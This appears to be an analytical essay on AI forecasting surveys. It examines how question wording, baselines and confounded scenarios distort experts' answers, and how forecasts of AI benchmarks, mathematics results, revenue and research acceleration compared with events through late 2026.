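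Researchers could promise to score only the forecasts for the scenario that occurs. With a proper scoring rule, this would still reward honesty, but only weakly. For a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 14% chance, a $100 prize for accuracy in that scenario is worth $14 on average, which is little reason to spend an extra hour on the forecast. Karger and colleagues instead offered prizes for the best explanations, which reward careful thinking whichever scenario occurs.

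If AI progress is rapid, researchers will see only one result for each outcome. Growth of 2%, for example, would be well below the economists' median forecast of 3.3% but comfortably within their range of 1.2% to 5.5%. Researchers would need many such cases to judge whether economists are good at forecasting the effects of AI.

### Why the difference between scenarios is not the effect of AI

The median economist forecasts economic growth to 2030 of 3.3% if AI progress is rapid and 2.0% if it is slow. The gap of 1.3 percentage points probably reflects more than the effect of AI. Worlds with rapid AI progress are also more likely to have plenty of investment and cheap energy, for instance, and less likely to have had a major war. These conditions would affect growth even if AI had no effect on it.

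An extreme example shows how misleading the difference can be. Suppose AI has no effect on growth at all, and there is a 20% chance of a war. Growth is 2.5% in peace and zero in war. Rapid AI progress has a 25% chance in peace and is impossible in war. If progress is rapid, there must be peace, so growth is 2.5%. If progress isn't rapid, the chance that there is a war rises to 25% (0.20/0.80), and mean growth is:

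0.75 × 2.5% + 0.25 × 0% = 1.9%

A correct forecaster would therefore predict 0.6 points more growth with rapid progress, even though AI contributes nothing.

This matters for the survey's estimate that AI would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050 if progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues started from a participation rate of 62% in early 2026. The economists' median forecast for 2050 is 55.0% under rapid progress, a fall of 7 points, and 59.2% under slow progress, a fall of 2.8 points. The researchers attribute the 4.2-point difference between these falls to AI. In a population of 270 million people aged 16 and over, that is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

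They warn in a footnote that this does not isolate AI's effect, because rapid and slow worlds would differ in other ways too. The estimate could also be too low. Even in the slow scenario, AI does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, so it may cause some of the 2.8-point fall. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030, so an economist who assumes slow progress until then may still expect extremely capable AI by 2050, which would make the two forecasts for that year more alike.

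The policy questions avoid part of this problem. Participants had to estimate the effect of each policy in isolation and ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. Without that instruction, an economist who believes that guaranteeing everyone a job creates jobs might still forecast low employment if the policy passes, because they expect Congress to pass it only in a severe slump.

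Researchers could word the AI questions similarly, asking economists to imagine that an unexpected discovery makes AI much more capable in 2027, while investment, energy prices and international relations stay as they would have been without it. The difference between that forecast and one without the discovery would be closer to what economists believe AI itself would do. But the forecast would be less realistic, because rapid progress is unlikely to leave everything else unchanged. A government preparing for rapid progress would also need to know what other changes are likely to come with it.

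## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Researchers can measure the effect of wording by giving two versions of a question to random halves of the same group. The two halves should have similar opinions on average, so a difference in their answers too large for chance must come from the wording. AI Impacts has done this in its surveys of AI researchers since 2016, and some of the answers differed by decades.

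Many people call all such differences framing effects. A commenter on titotal's post noted that psychologists seem to use the term more narrowly, for different presentations of the same information. Asking for a date instead of a probability fits that definition, but showing people a misleading baseline doesn't, because it changes the information they have.

### Tasks and occupations

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers forecast when machines could do every task, called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and another 774 forecast when every occupation could be automated, called full automation of labor. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap can't be due to one group being more skeptical than the other.

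Grace and colleagues report a similar gap in every round:

| Survey | HLMI 50% likely by | Full automation 50% likely by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The wording even affects the apparent trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the forecast date for full automation moved 28 years later.

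*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, called the two questions "logically similar". Occupations consist of tasks, and the definition of full automation uses "the task" to mean the work of a whole occupation.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds that the two dates can't both fit a sensible picture of the future, because AI would be better than people at everything, including AI research, two human generations before it could do every job. This is a good reason to doubt that both dates are right, but it doesn't show that any respondent believed both, since different people gave them.

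Bouchard cited the gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations as evidence of wording bias. Connacher Murphy replied that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are the same thing. Someone might think of a task as short and well defined, such as translating a page. An occupation also involves deciding what needs doing, handling surprises and earning people's trust. But a surgeon's decision whether to operate is a task too, so a respondent who leaves such things out is taking "every task" less literally than the definition requires.

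Grace and colleagues have become more cautious about attributing the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) to framing. In their January 2024 preprint, they discussed the gap under the heading "Framing effect of HLMI vs FAOL". In the version published in October 2025, they used "Differences" in the heading instead and wrote that they do not know what accounts for the gap. They point out that the questions differed in more than one word.

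One difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This can explain very little. Among people who gave the chance of each event within 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. If HLMI brings full automation with it, then:

chance of full automation ≥ chance of no disruption × 30%

For the left side to be only 2%, the chance of no disruption could be at most 2/30, or about 7%. The typical respondent would have to be at least 93% sure that a war or some other catastrophe will seriously disrupt science within 20 years.

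The other difference seems more important. Before the question about full automation, respondents forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a priest or a prime minister will probably give a late date for "all occupations". The HLMI group did not have to name the hardest task. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking half of that group to name one before forecasting.

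The 2116 date also obscures how much respondents disagreed. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the data for AI Impacts, found that many respondents put the chance of full automation by 2080 and 2100 close to zero, while many others put it close to 100%. The aggregate curve for HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, but the one for full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Because the 2116 date combines these opposing answers, it may match few respondents' own views.

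Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey, and seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, and one gave both dates.

Adamczewski combines the answers to the two questions with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A single estimate prevents people from quoting whichever date they prefer. But equal weight is a judgment call, and 2073 is not a typical answer to either question. If the lead-in about occupations caused most of the gap, the HLMI answers should get more weight.

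AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about survey methods that results were "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Answers also differ widely between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. A random half of respondents estimated the probability of HLMI by fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 17 years. Each respondent got the same type of question throughout the survey to avoid confusion. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines the answers of both halves.

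The median answers before any curve-fitting, from Adamczewski's reanalysis, show both wording effects:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until it is 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until it is 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until it is 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

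A writer could accurately cite this survey for either a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at everything within 20 years or a 10% chance that they will do so within 50 years.

The effect also occurs with nearer, more concrete events. Respondents asked for the chance that AI could replace retail salespeople within 20 years gave a median of 50%. Of those asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, only about 15% said 20 years or more.

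One likely cause is that asking "In how many years will this be 90% likely?" implies that the event will become likely at some point. A skeptic can answer 0% when the years are fixed and the question asks for a probability, but here has to write a huge number, as a few did. The mean answer for HLMI was about 457,000 years, although the median was 50.

The numbers in the question may also affect the answer. A respondent with no firm opinion who is asked for the probability at 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these years cover the relevant range, and choose probabilities that rise gently across it. Someone who is asked for the years that correspond to probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% may similarly choose round numbers of years that rise gently. Researchers could test this by asking some people about 10, 20 and 40 years and others about 20, 50 and 100. If the listed years have no influence,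 both groups should give the same probability for 20 years.

Comparisons can hold under both forms of a question even when the two forms give different dates. In 2023, the form that gave the later date put HLMI 34 years away, still closer than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022. Researchers' forecasts had therefore moved earlier with either form. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also used both forms, asking AI researchers and the public to predict both groups' views about AI that has experiences of its own. With either form, each group on average expected the other to be more willing to believe in such AI.

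As another check, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is close to the HLMI forecast and far from the 93 years for full automation. This doesn't show which forecast is right, because machines can't do everything until the slowest area reaches human level, and the 19 years is for the median area.

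### Percentages and odds

The largest known wording effect comes from FRI's 2023 report on its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is smaller by a factor of about 750,000.

According to Grace and colleagues, these answers came from members of the public with college degrees, not from the tournament's experts or superforecasters. AI researchers, who use probabilities in their work, may be harder to sway.

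The two versions of the question differed in both the form of the answer and the examples. People tend to think of percentages as whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, while the "1 in X" format has no such minimum. The examples probably pushed answers down further. One was the chance of being killed by lightning, given as 1 in 300,000. Anyone who feels that extinction is much less likely than that has to choose a smaller number, and 1 in 15 million is 50 times smaller. To separate the two causes, researchers would need four groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples.

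Bouchard cited the result as proof that wording could have distorted LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. Murphy answered that it shows a problem with measuring very small probabilities rather than a general effect of phrasing. That is largely right for LEAP's scenarios, because their three percentages have to add up to 100% and so can't all shrink by a factor of thousands. A smaller effect could still matter, and Murphy agreed that framing always has some influence.

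Murphy's distinction is less reassuring for other questions. LEAP's experts gave about a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050, and the form of the answer might greatly affect a number like that.

The same worry applies to the AI Impacts surveys, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Grace doubts that respondents meant a tiny number. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. It is hard to see why they would enter 5%, or the 10% or more that many respondents gave. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave about the same numbers as other researchers, or slightly higher ones.

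These arguments make it unlikely that 5% is a minuscule probability rounded up, but they don't show that it is a settled belief. The college graduates presumably weren't rounding 1 in 15 million up to 5% either. More probably, many of them had no particular number in mind until the question suggested a range. Grace also notes that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that nobody has shown that answers given as odds are more reliable.

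When AI Impacts kept the percentages and changed only the phrasing, the effect was far smaller:

| What causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median | Share of respondents giving about 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Even so, the answers aren't quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high, perhaps because naming a specific cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

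Comparing these versions can't reveal a bias that they all share. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Another AI Impacts question provides a partial check. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the median for "extremely bad" was also 5%. But that option gave human extinction as its example, and people who see five options may feel that each should get a few percent. A stronger test would ask some respondents to list the main effects they expect from AI, without mentioning extinction, and count how many bring it up.

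### Baselines and misread questions

Respondents also take cues from the background information in a question, such as LEAP's 2% baseline for the share of work hours in which people use generative AI. Even the revised baseline of 4.1% is uncertain, because Murphy and colleagues used the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%.

The median expert's forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the baseline the experts saw but only about four times the revised one. The report's summary describes the forecast as roughly four times the current level. Whether this description is fair depends on how the experts arrived at their answers. An expert who expected use to grow ninefold would have answered 37% if shown the revised baseline of 4.1%. One who pictured a 2030 workplace where a third of employees use AI for about half the day would have answered about 17% with either baseline. If the panel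 included both kinds of experts, its median with the revised baseline would probably have been between 18% and 37%.

A designer who knows a baseline is uncertain can give a range instead of a single number. Leaving the baseline out would be worse, because forecasters would then start from their own guesses about the present, and differences in those guesses would account for some of their disagreement about 2030.

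Another problem is that people can read the same question in opposite ways. Murphy and colleagues dropped LEAP's question about AI in school lessons for this reason. Suppose everyone expects teachers to use AI in 30% of lessons, but half of the panel thinks the question asks about lessons *without* AI. Half will answer 30% and half 70%. The average will be 50%, which nobody believes, and the panel will appear divided even though everyone agrees.

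### What survey designers can do

The best way to find out how much a wording matters is to randomly assign respondents to different wordings, but this takes many people. Suppose about half of respondents give rapid progress at least a 20% chance, and researchers want to know whether a new wording changes that share. If the AI Impacts survey's 2,778 respondents were split into two equal groups, a difference of more than about 4 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. With LEAP's 339 experts, the difference would have to be about 11 points. LEAP could run such tests on its roughly 1,400 members of the public, where the threshold is about 5 points, but experts might react differently. Murphy said in November 2025 that LEAP includes tests of framing and of how it collects answers, and that FRI would share more about them later.

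A randomized comparison can show that two wordings give different answers, but not which answer is better. Averaging the answers is reasonable if both questions are equally good, but if one question is misleading, the average will be partly misleading too.

Pretests can catch some problems before the survey begins. AI Impacts asks test respondents to think aloud, explaining how they interpret each question and arrive at an answer. A few such sessions might well have exposed the trouble with LEAP's school question, or with its question about what share of a future panel will choose each scenario. They are less likely to reveal the gap between tasks and occupations, because a respondent can understand either question without ever seeing the other.

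Researchers can find that kind of inconsistency by asking one person several questions about the same matter. A respondent who says 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations could then correct one of the dates or explain why they differ. But people like to appear consistent, so they may adjust the second answer to fit the first without reconsidering either. Researchers can avoid losing information by randomizing the order of the questions and recording the first answer before showing the second question.

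Researchers can also ask experts to explain their forecasts. LEAP's experts wrote explanations averaging 92 words, over 460,000 words in total for the first three surveys. If an expert wrote that AI use at work would grow ninefold and the baseline was later revised, researchers could recalculate the forecast. Explanations can also reveal misreadings of a question that pretests missed.

But people can only explain influences they have noticed. Someone who answers 1 in 15 million after reading an example about lightning will probably write about how hard it would be to kill everyone on Earth, and may sincerely believe this was the whole reason. The example's influence would show up only in a comparison with people who hadn't seen it.

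## How the forecasts have compared with events

By December 2026, AI had passed several milestones, especially in mathematics, that most forecasters had thought were years away. Forecasts of how people use AI and how it affects the economy have a more mixed record.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides the longest test so far. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, four of them about what AI systems could do. Three concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level it reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened:

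| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. All four events depended largely on how fast language models improved after 2022, so the forecasts should not be counted as four separate failures. If the events were unrelated, the superforecasters' answers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen (9.3% × 7.2% × 20.1% × 2.3%), and the experts' answers a chance of about 1 in 500. The results would then favor the experts by a factor of about 65. If the pace of improvement alone determined all four, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts,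 and the factor would be less than 4. The true factor is probably much closer to the second figure.

Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while experts had forecast $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them less accurate than experts on AI but more accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

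Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules do well when questions are about unlikely events that don't happen or quantities that change slowly, as many of these were. A forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate on AI benchmarks.

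The institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate people's short-run forecasts were and how they viewed the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI benchmark results are therefore weak evidence about whose long-term fears are justified.

### A year of benchmark scores

Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a publication that follows AI progress. They mostly found it through social media or the newsletter, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were far more bullish than LEAP's panel. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

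| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024. Some early respondents saw only older scores for two benchmarks: 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath.

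The forecasts were good, given how much most of the scores rose that year. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents had expected companies to avoid publicizing their models' hacking skills. The results are also less exact than they look. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and some of the strongest models were never tested on it.

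Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Even a perfect record of predicting benchmark scores wouldn't show which group is right about human-level AI, because people who agree on next year's scores can still disagree about how much those scores matter.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these answers is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, and three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters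 by.

### FrontierMath

LEAP's panel was much further off, though its forecast covered a longer period. In mid-2025, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Murphy and colleagues counted 90% as saturation, and only 23% of experts had a median forecast that high. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was 94% by September 2026.

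Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, compares this score with answers to the LEAP question, so the score should cover the same Tiers 1 to 3. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that AI had also solved every problem in the harder Tier 4 at least once. Any single model could still score below 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Epoch AI found that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, while the best single score was 80.9%.

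The difference between versions matters more than the tiers. The 94% presumably comes from the set that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026, while LEAP's rules call for the April 2025 version. If a model solved 94% of the 172 problems that Epoch AI left unchanged but got no credit for the other 128, it would score 54% on the old version. That is the extreme case, because a correction doesn't necessarily change the expected answer, but the official result could be much closer to the experts' forecasts than 94% is.

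Even on the old version, the best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to about 41% at the end of the year. A straight line through those two points reaches 75% in early 2027, almost four years before the date in the question.

Todd's own LEAP forecasts were 97% for 2030 and 32% for the end of 2026. The 32% may have been for the end of 2025, because LEAP asked about 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. If so, Todd was only about 9 points too low, whereas 32% for the end of 2026 would be a large miss.

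### The Millennium Prize Problems

In summer 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

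In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers verify each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

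The LEAP question nevertheless remains open, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. If a journal published the Riemann proof in mid-2027, the institute could recognize it in mid-2029 at the earliest. The Poincaré conjecture, the only problem it has recognized as solved so far, took seven years from publication. A similar delay would push recognition to 2034, making the correct answer for 2030 no.

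LEAP's rules also require a panel of five specialists to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably indispensable. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That suggestion seems to be the kind of help the rule describes.

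The 20% forecast for 2030 therefore depends on both AI's mathematical ability and how quickly the institute recognizes a solution. Someone who saw a 50% chance that AI would solve a problem in time, and a 40% chance that the institute would then recognize the solution by 2030, should have answered 20%. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP report, gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, largely because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a problem. The solutions came only a few months later than Hassabis had suggested, although other companies' AI produced them.

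Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of this kind. AI solved one less than two years after the survey. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027, partly because there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

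### Time horizons

In LEAP's eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, participants forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success, measured in human working time, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours when the round began. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

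That was still the latest measurement on METR's page in August. Much stronger models have come out since, so the year-end figure will very likely exceed all three forecasts. Todd had forecast 6 hours. Naam estimates 26.7 hours for 1 September, almost eight times the experts' median, but this is an extrapolation from a general index of AI ability rather than a result on METR's tasks.

Naam, who criticizes such extrapolations, calculates that this one is 133 times the time horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work (which implies about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). A forecaster could therefore greatly underestimate AI performance on the benchmark while greatly overestimating it on everyday research work.

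Forecasters in the same LEAP round also estimated when the horizon would reach 8 hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would mean doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. Time horizons had been doubling almost twice a year since 2019, and at that rate they would rise from 3 hours to 8 in about ten months, by early 2027. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown.

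Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, based a forecast on the trend, but progress still outpaced the forecast. The trend implied a 50% time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra raised that to 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress, with a 60% chance of a value between 15 and 40 hours. By early March, the estimate for the best model had already risen from 5 hours to 12.

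It may be impossible to score that forecast properly. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and almost all of Cotra's range is above that. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added longer tasks, but a year-end figure from the new set would come from a different test than the one Cotra had in mind.

### Revenue, work and the economy

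Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were less accurate than forecasts of benchmark scores. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

An outdated baseline explains part of the error. Respondents saw a baseline of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. Applying the same growth to the December figure gives about $22 billion, which would remove about 40% of the error. The rest arose because respondents underestimated growth, as revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

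The next round of forecasts was also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Even the bullish *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

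For the share of work in which people use AI, the comparison also depends on the baseline. Most LEAP participants expected about 4% by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%, so they again underestimated the level of use. But they had seen a baseline of 2% for late 2024, so they were predicting that use would double. It grew by only about 40% from the revised baseline of 4.1%, which means they overestimated growth.

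Other effects have been small so far. Most forecasters correctly expected no large change in economic growth or employment by now. AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

AI's test scores have risen faster than its effects on most of the economy, with revenue the main exception. Companies evidently pay a lot for models that still fall short of a good employee, including the six that Hong tested in November. Forecasts based only on benchmark scores would have been too low for revenue and perhaps too high for almost everything else.

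### Whose forecasts look best

In an overall ranking published in October 2026, Todd puts superforecasters and the public last because they underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also does well in the ranking, and progress on the measures Todd cites had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

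Todd expected rapid progress but acknowledges having underestimated it. The results for three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the predicted range, and the other two were much higher. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts were set about midway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also thought of improvement in percentage points, even though a doubling from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

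The ranking still depends on which forecasts Todd chose to score. AI has advanced most quickly in mathematics, programming and revenue, and a review of robotaxis, household robots and new drugs might have ranked the groups differently. Company leaders also have an advantage over survey participants, because they choose what to predict and a reviewer then chooses which of their remarks to count.

Reviewing forecasts before their deadline creates a further bias. A forecast that the best score will reach 75% by the end of 2030 is shown to be too low as soon as a score exceeds 75%, but it cannot be shown to be too high until 2031. Suppose a panel makes ten such forecasts, of which five are too low and five too high. By 2026, actual scores might have exceeded three of the low forecasts, while the high ones could all still prove correct. A review at that point would find three errors, all underestimates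 of progress, even though the panel as a whole was not biased.

Experts underestimated how quickly the FrontierMath score would rise. But the fairest evidence comes from forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament clearly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who answered more than two years later and expected much faster progress, were nearly right.

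### How forecasters changed their minds

LEAP's organizers asked twice how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, once in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Participants used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 compares with the rise of humans. Among the people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, the average expected levels were:

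| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts. Their most common choice for the most likely level was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" by 2026. The share of experts who considered the century level most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

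These are modest changes for nine months in which AI advanced quickly. The average probability that experts gave to level 9 or above rose from 32% to 35%, though both figures include people who answered only once. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. Because almost as many participants made large moves down as up, some of the changes may come from people answering a vague question differently on different days. The impact of AI in 2040 also depends on adoption, which is hard to infer from a benchmark score. The round closed before the autumn's mathematical results.

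The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. After publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025, its researchers pushed back their dates for the most important milestones during 2025, then moved them earlier in the first months of 2026. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, all the researchers who wrote the project's update expected it in 2027, barring a major deliberate slowdown.

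Good forecasts can change direction like this. A forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance, and sees an even chance that next month's evidence will raise this to 60%, must expect it to fall to 20% otherwise. If the evidence could only raise the figure, 40% would already be too low. A long series of changes in the same direction should worry a forecaster.

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8. They calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Only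 weeks earlier, Todd had reported that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns the speed of research at one company and the second covers a range of measures.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for this. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that the material could help other AI developers. METR notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. If the true acceleration were 1.3, at the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 (1.3^0.8), and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

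### What one surprise can show

Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Assuming METR is right, this might seem to prove that the model was wrong. But events with a 4% chance do happen. Someone who makes 50 unrelated forecasts of 4%, all of them perfectly judged, has an 87% chance of seeing at least one come true:

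1 − 0.96^50 = 87%

How much a surprise should change a forecaster's mind depends on whether another explanation predicted it better. Suppose the researchers had been 90% confident in their model, and had given a 10% chance to a rival model in which AI speeds up research much sooner. If the rival gave the observed acceleration a 40% chance, then:

chance of the acceleration = 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%

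chance that the rival is right, given the acceleration = 4% / 7.6% = 53%

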